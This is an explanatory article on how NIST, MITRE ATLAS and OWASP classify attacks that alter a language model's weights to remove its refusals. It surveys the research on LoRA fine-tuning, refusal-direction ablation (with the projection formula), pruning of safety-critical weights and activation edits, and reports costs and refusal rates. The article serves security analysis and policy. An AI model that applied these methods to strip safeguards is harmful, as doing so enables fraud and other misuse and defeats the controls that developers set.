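# How AI threat taxonomies classify attacks that modify model weights

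## Model weights, safeguards and threat taxonomies

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine how it turns input into output. Anyone who can edit the weights can change what the model does, including whether it refuses to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Such edits are collectively called weight modification. In a prompt jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and words the input so that the model produces something it should withhold.

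Security organisations classify attacks on AI systems in threat taxonomies, which developers consult when they choose defences. Many of these attacks target somebody else's system, for example by corrupting its training data, fooling a classifier with misleading inputs or stealing private information. Altering one's own copy of a model without affecting the people who rely on the original does not fit this pattern well.

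### What changes when the weights change

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It turns the tokens it has so far into rows of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with its own weights and hands the result on, and after the last layer comes a probability for every token that could follow. The intermediate results are the activations. They exist only while the model is working on a particular input, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. In compact form:

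probability of the next token = f(text so far; θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for all the weights and f for the fixed sequence of operations. Unlike a prompt jailbreak, which works on the text, weight modification changes θ, so its effect carries over to every later conversation and the attacker can then make requests in plain words. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also leave θ unchanged and alter the activations during the calculation. Researchers classify both weight modification and interference with activations as model tampering. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for how well safeguards survive tampering, includes both kinds of attack.

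Training sets the model's weights, θ, which start out more or less random. The training program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of the computing power.

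Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts. The procedure is the same when the examples show a model complying with harmful requests.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse requests in the first place. Pre-training, the first phase of training, uses mostly internet text and gives a model broad abilities, some of them unwelcome. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the later training with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on ideal answers that people had written to sample requests. People also compared outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adjust the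 first model's weights so that it produced outputs the reward model scored highly.

If a model is trained with refusal as the ideal answer to dangerous requests, its weights change to make refusals likely, just as training makes grammatical sentences likely. The model does not check requests against a list of banned topics.

Refusal training of this kind may leave the model's underlying knowledge largely intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of them, and further fine-tuning on a relevant task can revive a hidden capability with few examples. The finding concerns fine-tuning in general and allows for exceptions. Still, it fits the warning from Vassilev and colleagues that attackers may target safety training to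 "recover or re-enable" harmful capabilities, since capabilities can be recovered only if they are still there.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. A filter is a separate program, often a language model such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, that reads the prompt or the answer and blocks what it classes as harmful. A provider can also place standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every user's text. It can monitor logs for suspicious patterns and close accounts. All of these safeguards depend on whoever operates the model, who can choose not to run a filter. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) therefore describes guard models as still useful in deployment but unable to prevent changes to the weights themselves.

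### Three ways of holding a model

How much of this an attacker can reach depends on how the developer has made the model available.

| Form of access | What an attacker can touch | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The weights, the activations, the system prompt and any filters | Nothing in copies that others have downloaded |
| Hosted model with a fine-tuning API | Prompts and training examples, and through the examples the weights | The weight file, the activations, the checks on training data, the filters and the monitoring |
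| Hosted model that takes only prompts | Prompts, and sometimes a few settings for how the model generates text | Everything else |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. An attacker can modify it on private hardware, where the developer cannot see them, and try as many times as they like. O'Brien and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, as saying that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of such a model. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), finds that both open and closed models can have safeguards, but that those of open-weight models are much easier to remove. It also says that attackers may use an open-weight model to look for flaws in similar closed models, because probing the closed models directly would be subject to the provider's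 controls.

A fine-tuning API is a service that trains a provider's model on a customer's data. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer can then use the altered model but never receives its weights. This gives an attacker fewer options than downloading the weights would, since the attacker can influence them only through the examples, which the provider can inspect first. But *TamperBench* notes that attackers can craft training data that passes a provider's moderation and still makes the resulting model behave harmfully.

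*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting open releases, citing a 2024 demonstration in which researchers used fine-tuning to attack both Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts. The paper argues that any model outsiders can fine-tune has this weakness, so limits on open weights would close off one route and leave the other open. The demonstration supports the claim that hosted models share the vulnerability, but the two situations still differ, because a provider that discovers an abusive customer can delete the altered model and close the account, while the developer of a downloaded model can do neither.

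An attacker who can only send prompts has what NIST calls query access. This access varies by service: Vassilev and colleagues mention services that let users adjust the randomness of the output, or that return the probabilities behind each token along with the text. Attacks through query access leave the weights unchanged, so they don't alter the model for other users. An attacker who steals a copy of the weights is no longer limited to queries and has, for practical purposes, an open-weight model.

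### What a threat taxonomy is for

One purpose of threat taxonomies is to give machine-learning researchers and security staff, who came to the subject from different backgrounds, a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues describe "notable differences in terminology" between communities. For example, some catalogues apply "jailbreak" only to prompts, while others also apply it to altered weights.

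Shared names also let organisations record incidents in a form others can search and compare. MITRE (2023) describes one such record, an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of over $77 million.

The most important practical use of a threat taxonomy is choosing defences. A taxonomy usually lists countermeasures for each category, so how a team classifies an attack largely determines which defences it will try. A developer who treats every loss of refusal as a prompting problem will invest in input filters, which don't stop an attacker who runs a private copy of the model without them.

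Three frameworks matter most here, and they sort by different things.

*NIST AI 100-2* (Vassilev et al., 2025) divides attacks first by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's goal, and it links each attack to the access it requires. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the current edition in March 2025 as voluntary guidance for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems.

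MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base for security analysts and for people who build and deploy AI. MITRE, an American organisation that runs federally funded research centres, maintains it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. The current data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), are organised by attack step. Sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance to final impact, describe what an adversary is trying to achieve at each step, and techniques describe how.

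*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.* OWASP, an open-source security community, writes this list for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them. OWASP (2026) classifies by risk. It ranks the ten risks it considers most critical for applications that run on language models, with attack scenarios and mitigations.

### The axes of classification

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five axes. One axis is the type of system, which is either predictive AI, which assigns labels or forecasts values, or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Language models are generative, so only the other four axes can distinguish between attacks on them.

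**Life-cycle stage** is the point at which an attack happens. An attacker might corrupt the data or the model itself during training. After deployment, attackers usually rely on hostile inputs. Some catalogues classify attacks mainly by stage. *Input threats*, part of a separate OWASP guide, groups attacks that use crafted inputs against a deployed system, whatever the attacker's goal.

**Access**, which NIST calls capability, is what the attacker can query or change. Besides query access, NIST's generative AI taxonomy includes training data control, where the attacker adds or changes some training examples, and resource control, where the attacker plants material in a web page or document that the model will later read. It also includes model control, the ability to change the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues name two routes to model control, openly available weights and public fine-tuning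 APIs. The category therefore covers both someone who has the full weights and a customer who can only upload fine-tuning data, although the two cases differ greatly for defenders.

NIST's taxonomy lists four attacker **goals** for generative systems. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants. A privacy compromise exposes restricted information. Misuse enablement, which NIST added for generative AI, means getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. The attacker is then often the user, and the people at risk may have no connection with the system.

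**Knowledge** ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the system fully, through gray-box attacks to black-box attacks, in which they know little or nothing about its internals. An attacker's knowledge can differ from their access. For example, a customer of a fine-tuning API may alter weights they have never seen.

### One altered model, several labels

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses, and uses it to write fraudulent emails.

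Vassilev and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of training, so fine-tuning a released model to remove its safeguards is a training-time attack in their taxonomy. The developer might classify it differently, since it had finished training and released the model before the attacker touched it. Either way, the attack falls outside OWASP's input threats, because once the weights have changed, the attacker can get harmful output with an ordinary request.

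When attacks are classified by the attacker's access, modifying a model's weights to remove its safeguards falls under model control. So does model poisoning, in which a saboteur plants a hidden fault in a model and offers it for others to download, because it also works through control of the parameters. When attacks are classified by goal, removing the safeguards falls under misuse enablement. The most similar attack is then the prompt jailbreak, which has the same aim but needs no access to the weights.

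Classification by attacker knowledge is less settled. *TamperBench* describes changes to open weights as white-box. Vassilev and colleagues use a stricter definition in their section on predictive AI, where full knowledge includes the training data and an attacker who has the parameters but not the data counts as gray-box. Many developers release weights without the training data, so attackers who modify open weights would often be gray-box under this definition.

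Classification by risk depends on who faces the risk. A company that unknowingly builds a product on the altered copy has a supply chain problem, one of the ten categories in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The fraudster does not have this problem, because the fraudster's own application is working as intended.

When attacks are classified by step, altering a model's weights to remove its refusals comes early, before any victim has received an email. MITRE's catalogue puts the tools and other assets that an adversary prepares in advance under the tactic of resource development, and a model without refusals is such a tool. But the catalogue also mentions altered weights in its entry on jailbreaks, and its entry on poisoned models describes fine-tuning broadly enough to include this case.

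## How a change to the weights removes a safeguard

An altered model, whatever its label, results from replacing the original weights θ with a different set, θ′. Researchers have produced θ′ by further training, by deleting an internal signal for refusal, and by editing a small number of selected weights.

### Two ways past a refusal

Write f(x; θ) for the answer that a model with weights θ gives to a request x, and suppose that x is a plainly worded harmful request that the model refuses. An attacker who uses a prompt jailbreak keeps θ and searches for some other input x′ such that

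f(x′; θ) = harmful help

An attacker who modifies the weights keeps the plain request and replaces θ:

f(x; θ′) = harmful help

Shi, Chen and Shen point out in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) that a prompt jailbreak leaves the refusal behaviour in the model, so each new request has to defeat it again. Even when one wording works for many requests, the attacker has to include it every time. Finding the altered weights θ′ may take more effort at the start than writing a jailbreak, but a person who downloads the altered copy needs no skill in getting round refusals.

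### Further training

Full fine-tuning on examples of compliance can move every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a model with tens of billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. A layer of the model multiplies the numbers it receives, z, by a matrix of weights W. LoRA freezes W and adds a second path beside it:

h = Wz + BAz

Here h is the result, and B and A are two thin matrices that make up an adapter. Training changes only B and A. Suppose W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, with about 16.8 million entries. In an adapter of rank 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096. Together they have 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536 entries, or 0.4% of the number in W. But the adapter can change the output in only eight independent directions out of 4096.

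People can share an adapter as a small separate file to load alongside the original model, or add BA to W and share the result. The model computes essentially the same thing either way. A definition of weight modification that covered only changes to the original file would therefore exclude models altered by a separately loaded adapter.

In an early study, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed that removing safety training could cost less than $200 and require only one graphics processor. They trained adapters for three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had given extensive safety training. The largest had 70 billion parameters and belonged to the most capable open-weight family at the time.

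The researchers tested the 70B model on 783 harmful requests they had compiled across seven categories of misuse. The original model refused 744 of them (95%) and the altered model refused five (0.6%). The researchers also asked 103 questions about copyright, a subject missing from the training examples. With these included, the altered model refused only 1.9% of requests, so the training had weakened refusal even on topics it did not cover. For comparison, they tried a simple prompt jailbreak on the unmodified models, which still refused 35 to 55% of the time.

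The altered model did about as well as before on two tests of general ability. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. A human annotator read all 886 of its answers to the harmful requests and copyright questions, so the low refusal rate does not depend only on automated phrase-matching. The study counted refusals but did not measure whether the answers were accurate enough to help a criminal.

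### Refusal ablation

Refusal ablation, or abliteration, needs no training. It relies on the finding that many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's activations. At each layer, the activations for a token are a list of numbers, often several thousand long. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The further the arrow extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept seems to be present.

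Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal. Call it r, and give it length 1. Each layer adds its output to the running state, and the edit changes the weights so that no output can extend along r:

W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and rᵀ is r written as a row instead of a column. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. W produces an output, rᵀ measures how far that output extends along r, and the edit subtracts that much of r from the output.

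In a two-dimensional example, let r = (1, 0). If W would have produced the output (3, 2), its extent along r is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 2). An output of (300, 2) would also become (0, 2), so the refusal signal is removed even when a more alarming request would have made it stronger. Later layers, which would have turned the signal into a refusal, no longer receive it.

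The second number stays at 2 throughout, which is why a model keeps most of its abilities after the edit. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and the edit removes one. The model loses whatever else it had represented along r.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Unedited, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the researchers erased the direction r, the models refused less often and gave harmful answers. When the researchers instead added r to the activations during harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Because erasing r reduces refusal and adding it produces refusal, r must help to cause refusal, not merely accompany it. The researchers allow that r might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than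 refusal itself.

The effect on ability was small. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU changed by −1.4 to +0.1 percentage points, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by −0.7 to +1.5. But all five models did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes come close to the topics that models refuse.

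Editing the weights this way produces the same behaviour as leaving them alone and deleting the r component from the activations whenever the model runs. For this attack, the distinction between changing weights and changing activations matters only for distribution, since an edited weight file runs like any other model.

After the edit, a system prompt can still preserve some refusals in some models, but anyone who runs the model privately can leave it out. On a separate benchmark, the ablated Llama-2 7B gave harmful help in 22.6% of cases with Meta's default system prompt and in 79.9% without it. For a Qwen model of the same size, the figures were 79.2% with a system prompt and 74.8% without one.

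Arditi and colleagues also studied a prompt jailbreak that appends a string of odd-looking text to the request. In the one small model they examined, the string strongly suppressed the refusal direction. A hostile prompt may therefore produce, for a single answer, the effect that ablation makes permanent, although the evidence is limited to one model and one string.

Two years later, Shi and colleagues applied the method to a much larger model, with 320 billion parameters and a more complicated internal structure. Refusal rates fell by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven benchmarks, with no detected loss of ability. Some refusals survived every version of the edit, mainly for requests about violence, sexual content and hate.

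Later research has also complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including replies to requests that are dangerous, too vague to answer or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. Strengthening any of these directions made models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. When the safety direction was removed, refusals of harmful requests collapsed. The models still declined about 30 to 50% of the requests that called for some other kind of refusal, but those refusals matter little to an attacker who wants harmful help.

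### Editing a few weights

A third approach is to find and disable the weights that refusal depends on. This is difficult because a model needs general ability to refuse well. It has to understand a request before it can recognise it as a request for help with fraud, and then write a sensible reply.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models contributed to refusals and, separately, to general tasks. They identified about 3% of the weights as mattering only for refusals. Disabling these weights raised the models' compliance with harmful test requests from zero to more than 90%. The 7B model's average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

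When the researchers disabled the weights that contributed most to refusal without sparing those that also served general tasks, refusal disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%. Some weights therefore serve both refusal and general tasks. The attack can spare these and still remove refusal because enough of the weights behind refusal are not shared.

Later attacks by other researchers involve fewer components. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) cites a 2025 attack that disabled fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in the parts of the model it targeted, and reports suppressing refusal through a single neuron.

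Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested the reverse change. They copied some of the weights of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, and counted how many refusals this restored. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In both pairs of models they tested, copying the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. On one set of 30 harmful requests, the feed-forward weights restored 19 refusals, compared with five for the attention weights.

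So refusal is concentrated, but it does not behave like a separate part of the model. As Zong and colleagues transplanted more of the safety-trained model, refusals sometimes became rarer. In one pair of models, the transplanted feed-forward weights also caused refusals of 11 of 30 harmless requests. The test sets were small and contained only requests on which the two original models had disagreed, so the exact proportions may not hold for other requests.

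Freezing the few weights that carry refusal may not protect it. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety, then fine-tuned the rest of the model on ordinary, harmless data, which can also weaken refusals. After the longest run, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests when nothing was frozen and 89% when about two-thirds of the weights were. They think fine-tuning builds new routes around the old mechanism, so the frozen weights can remain intact but no longer determine whether the model refuses.

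### What the altered model loses

Research from 2025 and 2026 has found that removing safeguards has side effects, which vary with the method and the model. Early studies had suggested there were almost none.

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) applied refusal ablation and jailbreak-tuning to the same six models. Jailbreak-tuning is a variant of fine-tuning whose training examples include jailbreak prompts. Three of the models were ordinary chat models, and three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

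| Average change from the original model | Jailbreak-tuning | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, ordinary chat models | −62.3% | −74.4% |
| Refusals, reasoning models | −45.3% | −29.3% |
| General ability, all six models | −13.4% | −2.2% |
| Wrong answers about common misconceptions, all six models | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Summaries with factual errors, all six models | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |

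Each method was better at removing refusals on three of the six models. The methods differed more in how they affected the models' other abilities. After jailbreak-tuning, models made far more factual errors and often became much worse at following precise instructions. One Llama model's score on the instruction-following test fell from 79.9 to 30.9. Three of the six models also became less helpful with cyberattacks than they had been with their safeguards in place, while all six became at least slightly more helpful with cyberattacks after ablation. A low refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an altered model is.

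Ablation reduced ability by at most 0.6% in the ordinary chat models, but by 5.4%, 1.1% and 5.5% in the reasoning models, a difference that the average doesn't show. In one reasoning model, the refusal rate also fell only from 81.2% to 70.6%. With three models of each type, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that results from 2024 may not fully apply to models that reason at length.

The 13.4% loss does not necessarily apply to all fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues found no loss with a different training method, although they ran only two ability tests and neither measured how well the model followed instructions. The effect of ablation also depends on the implementation. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared several versions and found that arithmetic was the most sensitive ability. Changes in GSM8K scores ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 points, depending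 on the version and the model.

Ability tests can also miss changes in how a model makes judgements. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave original and ablated versions of two models the same evidence about 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange and asked whether each share would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, so there were no refusals to remove. Across 21,600 decisions, the ablated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence rose in one family and fell slightly in the other, so the side effects were not a general loss of inhibition. A single maker produced all the ablated models, and other people's edits might have different effects. But a company that builds on an "uncensored" model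 could get one that makes different decisions from the original, without the usual benchmarks showing the change.

### Why refusal comes off so easily

The usual explanation, which extends the "wrapper" finding to refusal, is that an attacker only has to disturb a thin layer because the knowledge underneath is still there. Researchers have been able to check predictions that follow from this explanation.

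One prediction is that a model that has stopped refusing should still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise harmful requests in eight chat models, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. Ordinary fine-tuning had substantially weakened refusal in 84 of these.

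At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last point before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size where refusal had weakened, and to 87% where it had not. The models' activations still contained the information that a request was harmful, but the link from that information to a refusal had weakened. A probe can show only what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. The fine-tuning data in this study were harmless, but Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that training on compliance with harmful requests also leaves this information nearly unchanged.

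Evidence that refusal is added late also comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which followed OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes intermediate versions, through its training. The directions that represent moral content had formed by the end of pre-training, and safety training only rotated them. The refusal direction had almost no counterpart in the pre-trained model, where the closest equivalent had a similarity of 0.155 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Removing the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate on the test from 25% to zero and barely affected the model's moral judgements. In a Llama model, however, refusal seemed to draw on a broader range of moral content, and the most detailed causal test covered only OLMo-3.

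*The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, reports a similar pattern in behaviour. Over the course of post-training, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model refused more questions on sensitive topics, but the answers it gave did not become less accurate. This is what one would expect if post-training had blocked access to the knowledge without changing the knowledge itself.

Refusal may also depend heavily on how an answer begins. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. If a change to the weights makes a different opening more likely, the rest of the answer tends to follow from that opening.

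This evidence comes from particular models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that it does not show that all aligned models share a single shallow structure. Wei and colleagues also found overlap between refusal and ability, which is evidence against the two being cleanly separate layers.

### Models that never had the knowledge

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge, the same attacks should achieve much less against a model that never learned it.

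O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some and leaving it in for others. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge, but the filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps, and often sooner. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid a safeguard that had only suppressed the knowledge.

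The result supports the explanation, but the experiment measured knowledge, not refusal. The models were not chatbots and had no refusal training to remove. The experiment shows that if a model lacks knowledge of a subject, an attacker has to teach it, which takes far more work than restoring access to knowledge the model already has.

A prompt can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. A further safeguard made this harder, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model (changing θ) and supplied the text (changing x).

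Some harmful uses require no special knowledge that a developer could filter out of the training data. Lermen and colleagues noted in 2023 that data filtering does not help when a capability has both good and bad uses. A model that can write a persuasive business letter can also write a persuasive fraudulent one, and refusal may be the only safeguard in its weights against doing so.

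## Fine-tuning circumvention in the NIST taxonomy

NIST uses the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for removing a model's refusals by further training. The 2025 edition of its taxonomy defines the term and specifies the access an attacker needs. But the numbered index at the front has no entry for it, and the sections on defending generative AI cover other attacks.

### Goals crossed with capabilities

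Vassilev and colleagues draw their classification of attacks on generative AI as four circles, one for each attacker goal. The outer layer of each circle shows the capabilities that can serve that goal, and labels connect them to particular attacks. An attack that serves several goals appears several times.

Attackers can pursue the same goal through different kinds of access. For misuse enablement, an attacker with query access can write a prompt jailbreak, while one with model control can carry out fine-tuning circumvention. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who use training data control to plant poisoned data, so that a particular word or phrase later works as a universal jailbreak.

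In misuse enablement, an attacker circumvents restrictions that include system prompts and RLHF, so the goal covers safeguards outside and inside the weights. Vassilev and colleagues do not specify which harmful uses count. Developers prohibit different uses, but the same techniques often defeat restrictions across models and kinds of misuse, and the taxonomy classifies these techniques.

### Six definitions

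The glossary of the 2025 edition defines the main terms as follows.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Fine-tuning that removes "model refusal behaviour or other model-level safety interventions" |
| Model control | An attacker's ability to change or set the model's parameters |
| Misuse enablement | "circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner on its use", for example restrictions meant to prevent harmful output |
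| Jailbreak | "A direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", for example refusals |
| Poisoning attack | An attack in which "an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage", for example through malicious data or changes to the training process |
| Model poisoning | A poisoning attack that "operates through model control" |

NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, which the system's main user carries out through query access. Fine-tuning a model until it answers plainly worded harmful requests is therefore not a jailbreak under NIST's definition. MITRE ATLAS uses the term more broadly.

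Fine-tuning circumvention covers only some of the ways to remove refusals. The glossary describes fine-tuning as further training, but refusal ablation involves no training. Ablating a model's weights requires model control and serves misuse enablement, yet the generative AI chapter has no name for the attack. The same is true of disabling the few weights that refusal depends on. If the attacker instead deletes the refusal direction from the activations, model control does not strictly apply, because the parameters never change. Arditi and colleagues showed that this produces the same behaviour as ablating the weights.

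The definition also implies a purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data may make it refuse less often, but this is not an attack because the company did not intend to remove refusals.

The definition of misuse enablement is less clear about who counts as the system's owner. The developer of an open-weight model trained it to refuse certain requests, but a person who downloads the weights runs their own system. If that person is the owner, they are only removing a restriction on themselves, which the definition does not cover. NIST evidently does not intend this reading, since Vassilev and colleagues list openly accessible weights as one way to gain model control, the capability they say is used for fine-tuning circumvention.

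Read literally, the NIST taxonomy's definition of model poisoning also covers fine-tuning circumvention. The taxonomy places fine-tuning in the training stage, so a person who fine-tunes away a model's refusals is using model control to interfere with it during training. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless name the two attacks separately, and their description of model poisoning focuses on attackers who offer malicious models to other developers.

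### What changed after the 2023 edition

NIST published the previous edition, labeled 2023, in January 2024. It had no glossary entry for fine-tuning circumvention or misuse enablement. Its fourth attacker goal for generative AI was "abuse", which Vassilev and colleagues defined as repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's own ends, such as promoting hate speech or writing malicious code.

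The older definition was based on what the attacker does with the system, while the newer one is based on the restriction the attacker defeats. A fraudster who gets a phishing email from a model without safeguards would fall under abuse but not misuse enablement, because there was no restriction to circumvent. Removing a model's refusals fits misuse enablement even before anyone has used the altered model for harm.

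The abuse category also included attacks in which a third party turned a chatbot against its user. In one demonstration, researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The 2025 edition instead discusses attacks through planted material under availability, integrity and privacy, so the fourth goal more clearly concerns users who defeat restrictions.

NIST also changed its list of capabilities for generative AI. The list in the 2023 edition included source code control, which covered changes to the learning algorithm's code and malicious code wrapped around a harmless model. Model control was in the glossary but not in that list. In the 2025 edition, model control replaces source code control, and fine-tuning circumvention is given as one use of model control.

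The earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy warned that fine-tuning a chatbot for a particular use might weaken its safety training, and it noted how easily researchers had turned open models to tasks their developers had not intended. It raised these points in a closing discussion of open problems, where the ease of subverting open models led to the question of whether such models should be allowed at all. For comparison, it cited cryptography, which society lets anyone use despite the risks, and genetic engineering, which society judged too dangerous for open access. The 2025 edition has no section on that question.

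### The missing index entry

The index was also new in 2025. In the talk *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) said that it would allow precise references to attacks and mitigations and make it easier for companies to build compliance-checking products. Each entry has an identifier beginning with NISTAML, so a missing entry matters more than it would in an ordinary book's index.

The table compares the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues name under each capability with their place in the index.

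| Capability | Attacks named in the text | Place in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Data poisoning | Availability and integrity |
| Query access | Prompt injection | All four goals |
| Query access | Prompt extraction | Privacy |
| Query access | Model extraction | Privacy, but only in the predictive AI half |
| Resource control | Indirect prompt injection | Availability, integrity and privacy |
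| Model control | Model poisoning | Supply chain attacks |
| Model control | Fine-tuning circumvention | None |

The generative AI half of the index lists nine entries under privacy compromises, six under integrity violations, and one, prompt injection (NISTAML.018), under misuse violations (NISTAML.04). Model poisoning has three identifiers across the whole index because the predictive half also lists it under availability and integrity.

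The NIST taxonomy lists supply chain attacks as a fifth heading alongside four attacker goals, although they are a way into a system rather than a goal. Model poisoning is the only generative AI attack under this heading. Fine-tuning circumvention would not fit there, because someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals for private use has not tampered with anyone's supply chain.

The entry "training data attacks" (NISTAML.037), listed under privacy, does not seem to cover fine-tuning circumvention. In the text, that identifier marks a paragraph on training-time attacks, which mentions fine-tuning but then discusses only data poisoning and model poisoning.

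Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a note about an error on page x, which NIST plans to correct in a future revision. Page x contains the predictive half of the index and the start of the generative half. The entry for misuse is on page xi, so correcting only page x would not fill the gap.

Later documents have not clearly filled this gap either. NIST (2025) planned to update the taxonomy every year, but in 2026 a related project was still using the 2025 edition. That project is producing control overlays, which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. NIST has renamed it from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. A bulletin, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, lists generative AI, predictive AI, AI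 agents and AI developers among the planned subjects. The outline that NIST (2026) released for discussion in January has "fine-tuning" in its title, but it concerns predictive AI, where there are no refusals to remove.

### Mitigations for other attacks

The generative AI chapter has three sections on mitigations, covering supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

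Vassilev and colleagues recommend defending against supply chain attacks by checking downloaded data against cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when a file changes. They also suggest filtering training data, scanning model files for vulnerabilities, searching a model's internals for hidden triggers, and designing applications on the assumption that the model cannot be trusted. These measures protect people who receive data or models from others, so a person who alters a model for their own use has no reason to adopt them.

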